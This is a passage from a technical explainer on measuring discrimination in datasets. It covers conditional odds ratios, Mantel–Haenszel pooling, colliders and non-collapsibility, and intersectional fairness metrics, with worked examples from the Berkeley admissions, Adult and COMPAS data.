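The overall gap arose because men and women applied to different departments. Departments A and B admitted 64% of their applicants, and the other four admitted 26%. About half of the men applied to A or B, compared with 7% of the women. If every department had admitted women at the rate it admitted men, 555 women would have got in, two fewer than the actual 557. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

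Conditional statistical parity requires groups to have equal rates within every stratum. Salimi, Howe and Suciu (2019), in *Data Management for Causal Algorithmic Fairness*, consider it approximately met at Berkeley if department is admissible.

### The ratio of observational discrimination

Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Capuchin*, propose a measure for such comparisons, the ratio of observational discrimination. Let S be 1 for the protected group and 0 for the other group, let O be 1 for the favourable outcome, and let a be the values of the admissible attributes in one stratum. The ratio is

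δ(a) = [P(O = 1 | S = 0, a) × P(O = 0 | S = 1, a)] / [P(O = 0 | S = 0, a) × P(O = 1 | S = 1, a)].

This is a conditional odds ratio, the other group's odds of the favourable outcome divided by the protected group's odds. The last column of the Berkeley table gives its value for each department, with women as the protected group. A value above 1 is a sign of possible discrimination against the protected group in that stratum, and a value of 1 is no such sign. Salimi and colleagues define the ratio for an algorithm's decisions, but the same formula works for recorded labels.

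The odds ratio is also invariant within each stratum. If Berkeley had randomly lost half of department A's rejected applications and a tenth of department F's, each department's odds ratio would stay about the same. The overall odds ratio would change, because the losses would alter the mix of departments.

### Choosing the attributes

Capuchin, a system for repairing training data, requires the user to specify which attributes are admissible. Salimi and colleagues say that only users can make this choice, because it is a judgment about which influences on a decision are acceptable. Capuchin doesn't require the user to specify how all the attributes affect one another, although many causal definitions of fairness do.

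Justifiable fairness is a causal definition. A process is justifiably fair if setting everyone's sex to male rather than female never changes the probability of the outcome when the admissible attributes, and possibly others, are fixed at chosen values. This holds if every causal path from sex to the outcome runs through an admissible attribute.

Conditioning on department doesn't always test this correctly. Salimi and colleagues describe two colleges where men and women have the same overall admission rate. The counts below follow from their percentages if 100 men and 100 women apply to each college.

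| College | Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | A | 16 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 16 |
| I | B | 16 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 1/16 |
| II | A | 10 of 10 | 40 of 50 | Infinite |
| II | B | 40 of 90 | 10 of 50 | 3.2 |

College I selects applicants by hobbies, which differ between men and women. The overall admission rate is 32% for both sexes, so the discrimination is visible only within departments. College II admits exactly the qualified applicants, who are half of the men and half of the women. Yet women appear disadvantaged in both departments, because in each one a larger share of the male applicants were qualified.

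Department in College II is a collider, an attribute that two others both affect. Sex and qualification are unrelated among all applicants, but both influence the choice of department, so they become related among people who chose the same one. In a medical example from *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025), trauma and disease both increase the risk of death. A patient who died without trauma wounds is therefore more likely to have had a disease, even if trauma and disease are unrelated among patients in general.

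The ratio of observational discrimination can avoid this error because it uses only those admissible attributes that belong to the outcome's Markov boundary, the smallest set of attributes that makes all the others useless for predicting the outcome. In College II, qualification alone predicts admission perfectly, so department is outside the boundary and the ratio equals the overall odds ratio of 1. But if the dataset did not record qualification, department would help to predict admission, and the ratio would wrongly indicate discrimination.

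Adjusting for a single attribute can change the result a lot, as marital status does in Adult. In the training part of the dataset, 61% of men and 15% of women were married and living with a civilian spouse. Of the people in such marriages, 45% had a high income, compared with 7% of everyone else. If women in each group had these rates, 1,336 women would have a high income. The actual number is 1,179, which is 12% lower. Without the adjustment, the shortfall is 55%.

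An auditor who treats marital status as admissible would therefore find a fairly small gap. Salimi and colleagues treat it as inadmissible. They also report that the income recorded for married people is household income, which would mean the label doesn't always describe the individual.

### Combining the strata

An auditor with many strata usually wants one overall value. Salimi and colleagues suggest averaging the odds ratios or, for categorical data, using a pooled odds ratio from meta-analysis, a set of methods for combining studies. A plain average can mislead. If men's odds are twice women's in one department and half of women's in another, the ratio of men's odds to women's averages 1.25, which suggests that men are ahead. The ratio of women's odds to men's also averages 1.25, so which sex appears to be ahead depends on whose odds are in the numerator.

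The Mantel–Haenszel estimator, which Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel published in 1959, avoids this problem. In stratum i, let a and b be the numbers of women with and without the label, c and d the numbers of men with and without it, and n the total. The estimator is

(sum of bᵢcᵢ/nᵢ) / (sum of aᵢdᵢ/nᵢ).

The Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio is a weighted average of the strata's odds ratios, with weights of aᵢdᵢ/nᵢ. Swapping men and women gives its reciprocal. For Berkeley it is 145.8/161.1 = 0.90, so men's odds of admission were about 10% lower than those of women applying to the same department. A logistic regression with sex and department as predictors also gives 0.90.

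Both methods are most useful when the odds ratio is similar in every stratum. At Berkeley, leaving out department A changes the estimate from 0.90 to 1.03, so women's apparent advantage comes entirely from that department. In College I, the Mantel–Haenszel estimate is exactly 1 because the two departments discriminate equally in opposite directions. The odds ratio for each stratum is therefore worth reporting as well.

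The mean difference also depends on how the auditor weights the strata. If each department is weighted by its total number of applicants, women's rate is 4.3 percentage points higher than men's. Weighting by the number of women who applied gives a difference of 0.1 points, and weighting by the number of men gives 7.1 points, because so many men applied to department A.

### Non-collapsibility

Even without confounding, the overall odds ratio can differ from the odds ratio in every stratum. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply for a job, and half of each sex pass a test.

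| Applicants | Men hired | Women hired | Odds ratio | Mean difference | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the test | 90% | 50% | 9 | 0.4 | 0.56 |
| Failed the test | 50% | 10% | 9 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| Everyone | 70% | 30% | 5.4 | 0.4 | 0.43 |

Sex and test results are unrelated here, so the test results can't explain any of the gap. Yet the odds ratio falls from 9 in each stratum to 5.4 when we combine the two strata. Statisticians call this property of the odds ratio non-collapsibility. The Mantel–Haenszel estimate is still 9.

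It arises because averaging rates is different from averaging odds. Men's odds are 9 in one stratum and 1 in the other, with a geometric mean of 3. But men's average rate is 70%, which is odds of only 2.33. Women's odds are the reciprocals of these, with a geometric mean of 1/3 and overall odds of 1/2.33. The odds ratio is therefore 3 × 3 = 9 within the strata and 2.33 × 2.33 = 5.4 overall.

The mean difference doesn't have this problem, because the overall difference is the average of the differences in the strata when both sexes have the same mix of test results. The impact ratio varies between the strata, but the overall ratio is still the average of the stratum ratios, weighted by men's hiring rate in each stratum: (0.9 × 0.56 + 0.5 × 0.20)/1.4 = 0.43.

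The odds ratio of 5.4 compares men in general with women in general, while the odds ratio of 9, which adjusts for the test, compares men and women with the same test result. Because the comparisons differ, the rise from 5.4 to 9 doesn't show that the test had been hiding discrimination. Logistic regression puts both odds ratios on the same scale, but the change between them doesn't measure how much an attribute explains. Two auditors who adjust for different attributes can also get different odds ratios without either making a mistake.

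If an attribute is unrelated to the group and the odds ratio is the same in every stratum, combining the strata always moves the odds ratio closer to 1, but never past 1. Non-collapsibility therefore can't explain the reversal at Berkeley, from 1.84 to 0.90. That change is mostly due to men and women applying to different departments.

### What the theory justifies

Scarone and colleagues describe the field's bias measures as heuristic and unprincipled. The same criticism could also apply to the ratio of observational discrimination, which Salimi and colleagues introduce with a short, intuitive explanation of odds.

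However, they also prove in their appendix that if the admissible attributes in the Markov boundary define the strata, a ratio of 1 in every stratum is equivalent to justifiable fairness. A combined ratio of 1 isn't enough, as College I shows. The proof assumes that the data are faithful to the causal structure, which rules out independence that arises only because effects happen to cancel out.

The objection is wrong about an odds ratio of 1 but largely right about other values, because the proof doesn't establish what a ratio of 2 or 3 means. A difference of zero or an impact ratio of 1 in every stratum would indicate fairness equally well, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer odds for measuring the size of a gap. An auditor who prefers them for that purpose has to rely on the earlier argument about invariance.

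Scarone and colleagues also class causal approaches, including work by Salimi, Howe and Suciu, as individual fairness, the idea that similar people should receive similar treatment. This ratio fits that category poorly because it compares the rates of groups within strata, and Salimi and colleagues say their definition doesn't guarantee fairness to individuals.

### The Capuchin experiments

Capuchin adds and removes rows until the label is independent of the sensitive and inadmissible attributes within each stratum. A model that learns this relationship well should then be justifiably fair. Salimi and colleagues compare several ways to choose the changes. The simplest, independent coupling, gives each combination of values its expected count within the stratum, much as reweighing does for the whole dataset. Another uses matrix factorization to find a close approximation to the original table.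 A third turns the task into a logic problem and uses a solver to look for the fewest insertions and deletions. Finding the smallest possible repair is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case.

If department is the only admissible attribute in the Berkeley data, independent coupling would reduce the number of women admitted to department A from 89 to about 70. The overall gap between men and women would grow from 14.2 to 15.6 percentage points. This is the intended result for someone who considers department admissible, but someone concerned about the overall gap would think it makes the data worse.

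The main experiments used Adult and about 7,000 COMPAS records. The admissible attributes for Adult included age, education, occupation and working hours. For COMPAS, the label was whether the person reoffended, and the admissible attributes were age, prior convictions and the severity of the charge. The researchers split each dataset into five parts for cross-validation and repaired only the training data. They then trained three kinds of model and measured the ratio in the models' predictions.

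All the repair methods reduced discrimination by this measure. On Adult, a partial repair with the solver removed almost half of it while lowering accuracy by only one percentage point. Dropping the sensitive and inadmissible attributes reduced discrimination by a similar amount but lowered accuracy more. The remaining gaps were mostly not statistically significant, and they generally favoured the protected group. On COMPAS, independent coupling and matrix factorization did better than the solver, and some repairs improved accuracy by reducing overfitting.

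Salimi and colleagues also tested two earlier methods designed to reduce overall gaps. On a simplified version of COMPAS, both made the overall rates more equal but moved the conditional odds ratio further from 1, although some of these shifts were not statistically significant. An auditor who checked only one kind of gap could therefore miss that a repair had widened the other.

Salimi and colleagues also compared COMPAS scores with actual reoffending among people with similar records. They divided white people's odds by African Americans' odds, and the 95% confidence interval for this ratio was 0.7 to 0.9 for reoffending and 0.3 to 0.5 for a high score. At the midpoints of these intervals, African Americans' odds were about 1.25 times white people's for reoffending and 2.5 times for a high score. Salimi and colleagues conclude that COMPAS overestimated the odds of reoffending by a factor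 of about two and that its scores are highly racially biased.

That conclusion may be too strong, because turning risks into labels can increase an odds ratio. Suppose two groups have reoffending risks of 45% and 55%, and a tool estimates both risks correctly and labels everyone above 50% as high risk. The odds ratio is 1.5 for reoffending but infinite for the high-risk label. Turning risks into labels could also explain some of the factor of two.

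### Conditional disparity and conditional dependence

Other measures can also compare people within strata. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed conditional demographic disparity in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021), as a standard starting point for evidence in European discrimination cases. In each stratum, it is

(group's share of unfavourable labels) − (group's share of favourable labels).

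The overall disparity is the average of the strata's disparities, weighted by stratum size. In Berkeley's department C, women were 65.6% of rejected applicants and 62.7% of those admitted, a disparity of 0.029. The disparity depends on the sizes of the groups. In department B, where 4% of applicants were women, it is only −0.009, although the odds ratio is 0.80.

Conditional mutual information is the average of the mutual information in each stratum, again weighted by stratum size. Mutual information is never negative, so gaps in opposite directions can't cancel out.

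*Measuring Database Unfairness via Dependency Quantification Under Differential Privacy* (Vologdin, Tao and Gilad, 2026) proposes a substitute for it that still works when data holders add noise to protect privacy. The paper calculates the total variation distance in each stratum between the actual table and the table expected under independence, then averages these distances, squares the average and doubles the result. For Adult without conditioning, the gap of 1,415 rows in each cell gives a distance of 0.087, so the measure is 2 × 0.087² = 0.015.

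The table applies these measures to the six Berkeley departments and College I. The conditional odds ratio is the Mantel–Haenszel estimate, and the mean difference is men's rate minus women's.

| Measure | Berkeley, overall | Berkeley, by department | College I, overall | College I, by department |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds ratio | 1.84 | 0.90 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean difference | 0.142 | −0.043 | 0 | 0 |
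| Demographic disparity (women) | 0.144 | −0.019 | 0 | 0 |
| Mutual information | 0.0103 | 0.0024 | 0 | 0.126 |
| Total variation measure | 0.0093 | 0.0005 | 0 | 0.074 |

Only the last two measures detect the discrimination in College I. Vologdin and colleagues require this of any measure of unfairness, which they say should be zero only when the independence condition holds exactly. But these measures would mislead an auditor who assumed that any remaining dependence at Berkeley disadvantaged women, because about 88% of the conditional mutual information comes from department A, where women did better. The total variation measure is lower than the conditional mutual information at Berkeley because it averages the distances before squaring them, which reduces the effect of a gap concentrated in one department.

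Vologdin and colleagues also measure the approximate number of rows to add or remove to repair the data, and the total contribution of the 500 rows that contribute most to the dependence. By all three measures, income in Adult depended more on sex than on race. The estimated repair was 4,574 rows for sex and 1,228 for race. These estimates are probably too high, because the researchers repaired the data in blocks of 100 rows, and blocks that small contain gaps by chance.

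They also require that checking additional independence conditions never lower the total. But conditioning on more attributes can either lower or raise the mutual information. For example, conditioning on department lowers it at Berkeley and raises it in College I.

### Attributes that discrimination has affected

An admissible attribute can be a result of discrimination. Suppose a company places 80% of men and 20% of women in its senior grade, although they are equally qualified. It then gives a bonus to 60% of senior staff and 10% of junior staff, regardless of sex. Half of the men receive a bonus, compared with 20% of the women, so the odds ratio is 4 overall, but it is 1 within each grade. An auditor who adjusts for grade will find that the company awards bonuses fairly, but will miss the discrimination in how it assigns grades.

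In US litigation over pay and promotion, lawyers call such an attribute a tainted variable. Adjusting for it can even hide discrimination at the later stage. If women needed better results than men to reach the senior grade, the senior women would be better qualified on average, and equal bonus rates could mean the company was undervaluing them.

The same concern applies to the Capuchin experiments. Salimi and colleagues acknowledge that race may influence the admissible attributes for COMPAS, such as prior convictions, and that sex influences education and occupation in Adult, but they treat these influences as fair for the purposes of the experiments. If police arrest black people more often for the same behaviour, however, defendants with the same number of convictions may have behaved differently.

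Leaving the attribute out isn't always better. If the company had assigned grades purely by qualification, and qualifications really did differ between the groups, an auditor using the overall odds ratio would wrongly attribute the gap to the bonus decisions. The auditor can investigate by treating the attribute as a label and measuring how far it differs between the groups. The odds ratio for the company's senior grade is 16, which is a reason to examine how grades are assigned but doesn't explain why they differ.

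At Berkeley, the corresponding gap is in applications to departments A and B. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell argued that upbringing and earlier education had steered women towards fields with more competition for places, less funding and poorer job prospects. Treating department as admissible is reasonable for judging the admissions committees, which didn't choose where people applied, but not for judging whether women had an equal chance of reaching graduate school.

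## Intersectional groups and small counts

Combining sensitive attributes divides a dataset into smaller groups, just as conditioning does, but an auditor who skips this step can miss a large gap. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, describe a decision rule that favours only black men and white women. With 50 people in each combination of sex and race, the results are:

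| People with the favourable label | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 50 of 100 |
| White | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 50 of 100 |
| Total | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 100 of 200 |

A label can apply to half of each sex and half of each race, yet to no black women and no white men. An auditor who checks sex and race separately will find no gap. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, and they found similar violations in standard models trained on real data.

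The obvious remedy is to treat each combination of attributes as a separate group, but ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 combinations, many of which may contain only a few people or none. The auditor then has to summarise many rates and work out which gaps are more than noise.

### Differential fairness and worst-case ratios

Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, proposed a measure called differential fairness. For each label, we divide the highest group rate by the lowest and take the logarithm. The measure, ε, is the largest result for any label:

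ε = max over labels of ln(highest group rate / lowest group rate).

The ratio of any two groups' rates, for any label, must then lie between e^−ε and e^ε. If all the rates are equal, ε is 0. An impact ratio of 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule, corresponds to an ε of 0.22. For the four COMPAS groups, the largest ratio is 2.10, between the rates of high scores for non-white men (14.5%) and white women (6.9%), so ε is 0.74.

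*Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons* (Ghosh, Genuit and Reagan, 2021) instead divides the lowest rate by the highest and, when there are several labels, reports the smallest ratio. For COMPAS this is 0.48. The ratio always equals e^−ε, so it contains the same information as ε, but it is easier to explain and closer to what New York's Local Law 144 requires.

Foulds and colleagues prove that ε for a single attribute can't exceed ε for a combination that includes it. A larger group's rate is an average of its subgroups' rates, so it can't be above the highest or below the lowest. In COMPAS, ε is 0.56 for race and 0.44 for sex, both below the 0.74 for the combination.

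This holds even in a case of Simpson's paradox. In their example, a university admits 93.1% of gender A and 86.7% of gender B among applicants of race 1, and 73.0% and 68.8% among applicants of race 2. Gender A has the higher admission rate within each race but the lower rate overall, at 78.0% against 82.6%. ε is 1.51 for the four groups, because the highest rejection rate is 4.5 times the lowest. It is 0.87 for race alone and 0.23 for gender alone.

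With ten yes-or-no attributes, an auditor can therefore check the 1,024 full combinations and skip the other 58,024 groups, which are defined by only some of the attributes. The same shortcut works for the largest difference in rates and the largest odds ratio, because a merged group's odds also lie between the odds of its parts.

Foulds and colleagues define another version for admissible attributes, which uses the largest ε in any stratum. The overall ε can exceed this value, although they state a theorem that it can't. Suppose one department admits 80% of applicants and another 20%, regardless of sex, so that ε is 0 in both. If 90 of 100 men and 10 of 100 women apply to the first department, and the rest apply to the second, the overall admission rates are 74% and 26%, and ε is 1.05. Unlike merging groups, merging strata can increase ε, because men and women may apply to the departments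 in different proportions.

### Subgroup fairness

Kearns and colleagues' own measure takes group size into account. For each group, it is

(group's share of the dataset) × |group's rate − overall label rate|.

A decision rule satisfies subgroup fairness at level γ if no group in a chosen collection has a value above γ. The same measure can be calculated for recorded labels. It equals group share × overall label rate × |Uniform Bias|, because the last two factors multiply to give the absolute difference between the group's label rate and the overall rate. This is also the number of missing or surplus labels divided by the number of records, which for women in Adult is 1,415/32,561 = 0.043.

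The table shows how the weighting affects the results for high COMPAS scores. The last column compares each group with the group whose rate is furthest from its own, with the higher rate on top.

| Group | Share of records | Uniform Bias | Subgroup value | Largest ratio of rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-white men | 51.2% | −0.290 | 0.0167 | 2.10 |
| White men | 26.9% | 0.306 | 0.0092 | 1.86 |
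| Non-white women | 13.0% | 0.249 | 0.0036 | 1.72 |
| White women | 8.9% | 0.384 | 0.0039 | 2.10 |

White women's label rate is the furthest from the overall rate, but their subgroup value is less than a quarter of non-white men's. Foulds and colleagues object that weighting groups by size neglects the minorities that intersectional analysis is meant to protect. In their example, the favourable rate is 80% for a majority and 10% for a minority. If the minority shrinks from half of the people to 1%, the subgroup value falls from 0.175 to 0.007, while ε stays at 2.08.

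Kearns and colleagues weight each group by its share of the dataset for a statistical reason. In a dataset of 60,000 people, a group of 40 with a rate of 20% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Multiplying by the group's share reduces this to less than 0.01 percentage points. The reliability of the weighted subgroup values therefore depends mainly on the size of the whole dataset, whereas ε is reliable only if every group is large enough. Foulds and colleagues accept this limitation because they expect auditors to combine only two or three attributes.

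They calculated both measures for Adult:

| Attributes combined | ε | Largest ratio of rates | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality (US or other) | 0.22 | 1.2 | 0.0045 |
| Race | 0.92 | 2.5 | 0.0128 |
| Sex | 1.03 | 2.8 | 0.0434 |
| Sex and nationality | 1.15 | 3.2 | 0.0431 |
| Race and sex | 1.75 | 5.8 | 0.0451 |
| All three | 1.98 | 7.2 | 0.0455 |

Adding nationality to sex lowers γ slightly, because it divides women's shortfall between two groups. An auditor using subgroup fairness should therefore include the larger groups, such as all women, in the collection, which Kearns and colleagues' definition allows. Each group's value measures how many labels are out of place as a share of the whole dataset, so γ can be low even when a small group is severely disadvantaged.

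### One attribute at a time

*Measuring and Mitigating Bias for Tabular Datasets with Multiple Protected Attributes* (Duong and Conrad, 2024) gives two ways to measure differences between groups in a dataset with several sensitive attributes. The intersectional measure combines the gaps between every pair of intersectional groups, for example by taking the largest. The other measure combines the gaps between groups for each attribute separately, then takes the maximum or the sum across attributes.

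In the smallest example, an old man and a young woman have the favourable label, and an old woman and a young man don't. The intersectional measure is 1, although measuring age and sex separately gives 0. For high scores in COMPAS, the largest gap between the four groups defined by race and sex is 7.6 percentage points. The separate gaps are 5.7 points for race and 4.4 for sex, so the larger of the two understates the intersectional gap, and their sum of 10.1 points overstates it.

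Duong and Conrad recommend the separate measure when there are many groups or when intersectional discrimination isn't considered important. The first reason is sound, because gaps between tiny groups are unreliable. But the data alone can't justify the second, because the separate measure can be zero even when the intersectional gap is as large as possible.

### Kanubala and Valera's synthetic datasets

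Intersectionality is a term that the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced in the 1980s. It refers to more than the existence of small groups. Its central claim is that the harm to black women from racism and sexism can be greater than the sum of the two. Kanubala and Valera (2025), in *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*, tested whether the usual measures detect this kind of discrimination. They define the interaction between sex and race as

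(black women's rate − white women's rate) − (black men's rate − white men's rate).

If this is zero, the racial gap is the same for both sexes, and the effects of sex and race simply add up.

They generated five datasets of 10,000 fictional loan applicants, with equal chances of being male or female and black or white. Education, income, savings and the requested loan affected the decision. Three coefficients controlled the direct effects of sex, race and their combination.

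| Scenario | Sex | Race | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Single attribute | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Multiple (additive) | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Intersectional | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Compounded | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.18 |

Kanubala and Valera applied four measures to the labels: one minus the worst-case ratio, the ratio between any two groups, the lift and subgroup fairness. The values were lowest with no bias, followed by the single-attribute, intersectional, additive and compounded scenarios. All four measures rose when the researchers gradually strengthened either the additive effects or the interaction. They conclude that the measures respond more to additive effects than to interaction and can't be used to tell the two apart.

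They also trained a logistic regression on each dataset, with about 94% accuracy, and applied eight measures to its predictions. In the additive and compounded scenarios, most values were higher than in the original data.

The paper gives convincing evidence that the measures can't separate the two kinds of effect, and simple arithmetic shows the same. Both rows below describe four groups of equal size.

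| | White men | White women | Black men | Black women | Interaction | Worst-case ratio | Subgroup fairness (γ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 60% | 50% | 50% | 40% | 0 | 0.67 | 0.025 |
| Interaction | 60% | 60% | 60% | 40% | −20 points | 0.67 | 0.038 |

The worst-case ratio is the same in both rows because it uses only the highest and lowest rates, while an interaction depends on all four.

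The evidence that the measures respond more to additive effects is weaker. In this example, γ is higher for the interaction, so the ranking of the scenarios depends on the chosen coefficients. The paper also rescales each measure so that its lowest value across the five datasets is 0 and its highest is 1, which preserves the order of the scenarios but not the original values. The near-zero results for the unbiased dataset therefore show only that it had the lowest values, and the measures may not have been close to zero before rescaling.

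The intersectional scenario also doesn't fit its definition well. Kanubala and Valera define purely intersectional discrimination as an interaction with no overall gap by sex or by race, but their combination term affects only black women, and so changes the averages for all women and all black people. In the second row of the table, the overall rate is 50% for women and 60% for men. The gerrymandering example fits their definition better, and both the worst-case ratio and the largest difference reach their extremes there.

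The distinction can matter in law. In *Parris v. Trinity College Dublin*, which the paper cites, a pension scheme paid a survivor's benefit only if the employee had married or entered a civil partnership before turning 60. Ireland had no civil partnerships until 2011, so gay employees born before 1951 could not qualify. In 2016, the EU Court of Justice found no discrimination based on age or sexual orientation alone and declined to recognise the combination of the two as a separate category.

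### Interaction depends on the scale

An interaction on one scale can disappear or reverse on another. In COMPAS, though, the racial gap is larger among men than among women whether it is measured by odds ratios or by differences in rates. The odds ratio between non-white and white people for a high score against a low one is 2.22 among men and 1.31 among women. The gap in the rate of high scores is 6.7 percentage points among men and 1.5 among women.

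Measured in rates, the interaction is 5.2 percentage points. If the gaps by race and sex had added up, non-white men would have a high score 9.3% of the time instead of 14.5%, which would mean about 1,610 fewer high scores. But the same interaction could mean that white men have unusually few high scores. Four groups give only one interaction to measure, so the data can't show which group is the exception.

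The two scales can also disagree. Suppose the rates of a high-risk label are:

| | White | Non-white | Difference | Ratio of rates | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 2% | 6% | 4 points | 3.00 | 3.13 |
| Men | 40% | 50% | 10 points | 1.25 | 1.50 |

The racial gap is larger among men if we measure it as a difference in rates, but larger among women if we measure it as a ratio or odds ratio. Both descriptions are correct. Closing the gap would remove the label from 100 of every 1,000 non-white men and 40 of every 1,000 non-white women, although non-white women's rate is three times white women's.

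If sex and race both affect the rate, and the racial gap in percentage points is the same for men and women, then the ratio of the racial groups' rates must differ by sex. The odds ratio usually differs too. The exception is when the four rates are symmetrical around 50%, such as 30% and 50% for one sex and 50% and 70% for the other.

This complicates Kanubala and Valera's additive scenario. They define interaction using differences in rates, but their model adds the effects inside a non-linear function. If the function is logistic and the baseline rate is 50%, coefficients of 0.85 and 0.90 raise the rate to 70.1% and 71.1% separately, and to 85.2% together. Adding the two increases to the baseline would give 91.2%, so the data would have an interaction of −6 points by their definition, even with a combination coefficient of zero.

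As with a single gap, the choice of scale depends on the purpose and how the data was sampled. Differences help in counting the people affected, while odds ratios suit data sampled at a different rate for each label.

### Standard errors and empty cells

If a, b, c and d are the counts in a two-by-two table, the standard error of the logarithm of the odds ratio is approximately

√(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d).

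The standard error of the log odds ratio depends mostly on the smallest count. For Adult, it is 0.034, mostly because there are only 1,179 high-earning women. If we compare a group of 40 people, four of whom have the label, with a very large group, the standard error is about √(1/4 + 1/36) = 0.53. The 95% confidence interval then runs from the estimated odds ratio divided by 2.8 to the estimate multiplied by 2.8, so an estimate of 2 would have an interval from 0.7 to 5.6.

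Interactions are harder to estimate because they combine the uncertainty of two odds ratios. In COMPAS, the odds ratio for race is 1.70 times as high among men as among women, with an interval of 1.46 to 1.97 if every record is independent. But the dataset has about three scores per defendant. If we treat each set of three as one observation, the interval widens to 1.31 to 2.19, which still excludes 1.

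In four groups of equal size with similar rates, the interaction in rates has twice the standard error of the average racial gap. An auditor therefore needs four times as many people to estimate it with the same margin of error.

The formula for the standard error fails if a cell is empty, so auditors again add 0.5 to every cell. This also reduces the bias of the estimated log odds ratio when counts are small but not zero. Suppose nobody in a group of 10 has a label that 2,000 of 10,000 other people have. The corrected odds ratio is

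(0.5/10.5) / (2,000.5/8,000.5) = 0.19.

The standard error is 1.45, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.01 to 3.3. If the group's true rate were 20%, like everyone else's, there would be an 11% chance of seeing no labels among 10 people. The correction makes the estimate finite, but the data are still too limited to establish a gap.

### Smoothing

Foulds and colleagues smooth the rates before calculating ε. They add a constant, α, to the count for every label, so a group's estimated rate becomes

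(count with the label + α) / (group size + number of labels × α).

With α = 1, women's rate of high income in Adult stays at 10.95% to two decimal places. For a group of 10 with no high earners, the estimate rises from 0% to 1/12, or 8.3%.

The formula pulls every group's estimated label frequencies towards equality, which can be misleading when one label is rare. A group with no people would have an estimated rate of 50%. In Adult, this is well above the rates for men and women, so adding an empty group would raise ε from 1.03 to 1.52. Molina and Loiseau (2022), in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, write that such a group doesn't affect the largest ratio, but with two labels this is true only if some of the other groups' rates are above 50% and some are below. Foulds and colleagues' definition avoids the problem by excluding groups that have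 no chance of occurring.

An alternative is to pull each group towards the overall label rate. Adding two imaginary people with Adult's overall rate of 24.1% would give the group of 10 an estimated rate of 0.48/12 = 4.0%, and an empty group would get the overall rate. This makes more sense when groups are likely to be similar, but it can hide a real disadvantage in a small group. *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* (2018) uses statistical models to estimate rates for groups with little data, but Molina and Loiseau note that these estimates come without guarantees.

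### Why the largest gap is usually too large

Suppose every group in a dataset of 800 people has a true rate of 20%. As we divide the people evenly into more groups, chance alone produces larger gaps between their observed rates. The values below use a normal approximation.

| Yes-or-no attributes | Groups | People per group | Expected largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 400 | 2.3 points |
| 2 | 4 | 200 | 5.8 points |
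| 3 | 8 | 100 | 11.4 points |
| 4 | 16 | 50 | 20.0 points |

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) show in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* that this upward bias affects the largest difference, the largest ratio and other common summaries. They studied gaps in model performance, but the same reasoning applies to label rates. Noise may therefore explain some of the increase in ε that Foulds and colleagues found as they combined more attributes in Adult. Lum and colleagues report that some combinations of race and sex in Adult have fewer than 50 people, and that many combinations of race and ten-year age band have only one.

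They propose using the variance of the groups' rates, because its bias has a simple formula:

expected observed variance = true variance + average sampling variance.

An auditor can estimate the sampling variance from each group's rate and size, then subtract it from the observed variance. In the last row of the table, sampling accounts for all of the expected observed variance of 0.0032, so the corrected value is zero on average.

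Confidence intervals need another correction. Bootstrapping, a common way to calculate them, draws repeated samples from the data and recalculates the measure each time. This resampling adds a second source of random variation, so the results are again too high. Lum and colleagues' "double-corrected" estimator corrects for both sources. In their example with the Adult dataset, the gaps in a model's performance between groups were statistically significant with the uncorrected measures but not with the corrected estimate.

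The corrected variance is a better test of whether the groups differ overall, but it doesn't identify which group is worse off. It also gives all groups equal weight, so a severe gap for one group out of fifty may barely affect it. An auditor can use it alongside a table of rates with confidence intervals. Dropping small groups also reduces the noise, but Lum and colleagues point out that it can exclude people who are already marginalised.

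### Estimates from single attributes

Molina and Loiseau asked whether an auditor could estimate the largest intersectional gap without measuring every group. Their measure is the same as ε. They proved that if the sensitive attributes are independent of one another, both in the whole dataset and among people with each label, then for each label the largest ratio between intersectional groups is the product of the largest ratios for the separate attributes.

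For high scores in COMPAS, the ratios are 1.75 for race and 1.56 for sex. Their product is 2.73, but the largest ratio between intersectional groups is actually 2.10. The product is too high because race and sex are not independent among people with high scores, where non-white people account for 78% of men's records but only 64% of women's. The product can also be too low, as in the gerrymandering example, where it is 1 but the true ratio is infinite. The largest ratio for a single attribute, 1.75 for COMPAS, is always a lower bound.

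Their upper bound has a weaker guarantee. Imagine choosing a label at random in proportion to its frequency, then choosing two people with that label and comparing their groups' rates for it. For any chosen probability δ, the ratio exceeds the bound in at most a share δ of these comparisons. The bound on the log ratio is

(sum of the log ratios for the separate attributes) + 2√2 × s/√δ,

where s is zero under independence and grows as the attributes become more dependent. With δ at 10%, the bound for COMPAS is a ratio of about 11, far above the actual maximum of 2.10. Molina and Loiseau acknowledge that their bounds are not very effective in practice.

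Their estimates were more useful. They measured the gaps in a poverty model's predictions across combinations of eight attributes, using 2,458,285 records from the 1990 US census. With samples of 100 to 2,000 people, the product of the separate ratios usually had a lower error than smoothing. At 2,000 people, the smoothed estimates depended mainly on α and hardly changed when the true value did.

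The researchers also developed a compromise that measures some attributes jointly when there is enough data. Their algorithm merges attributes into blocks. At each step, it chooses the merge that brings the blocks closest to independence, and it stops when any further merge would leave some combination of group and label with no records. As the dataset grows, the estimate approaches the true intersectional value.

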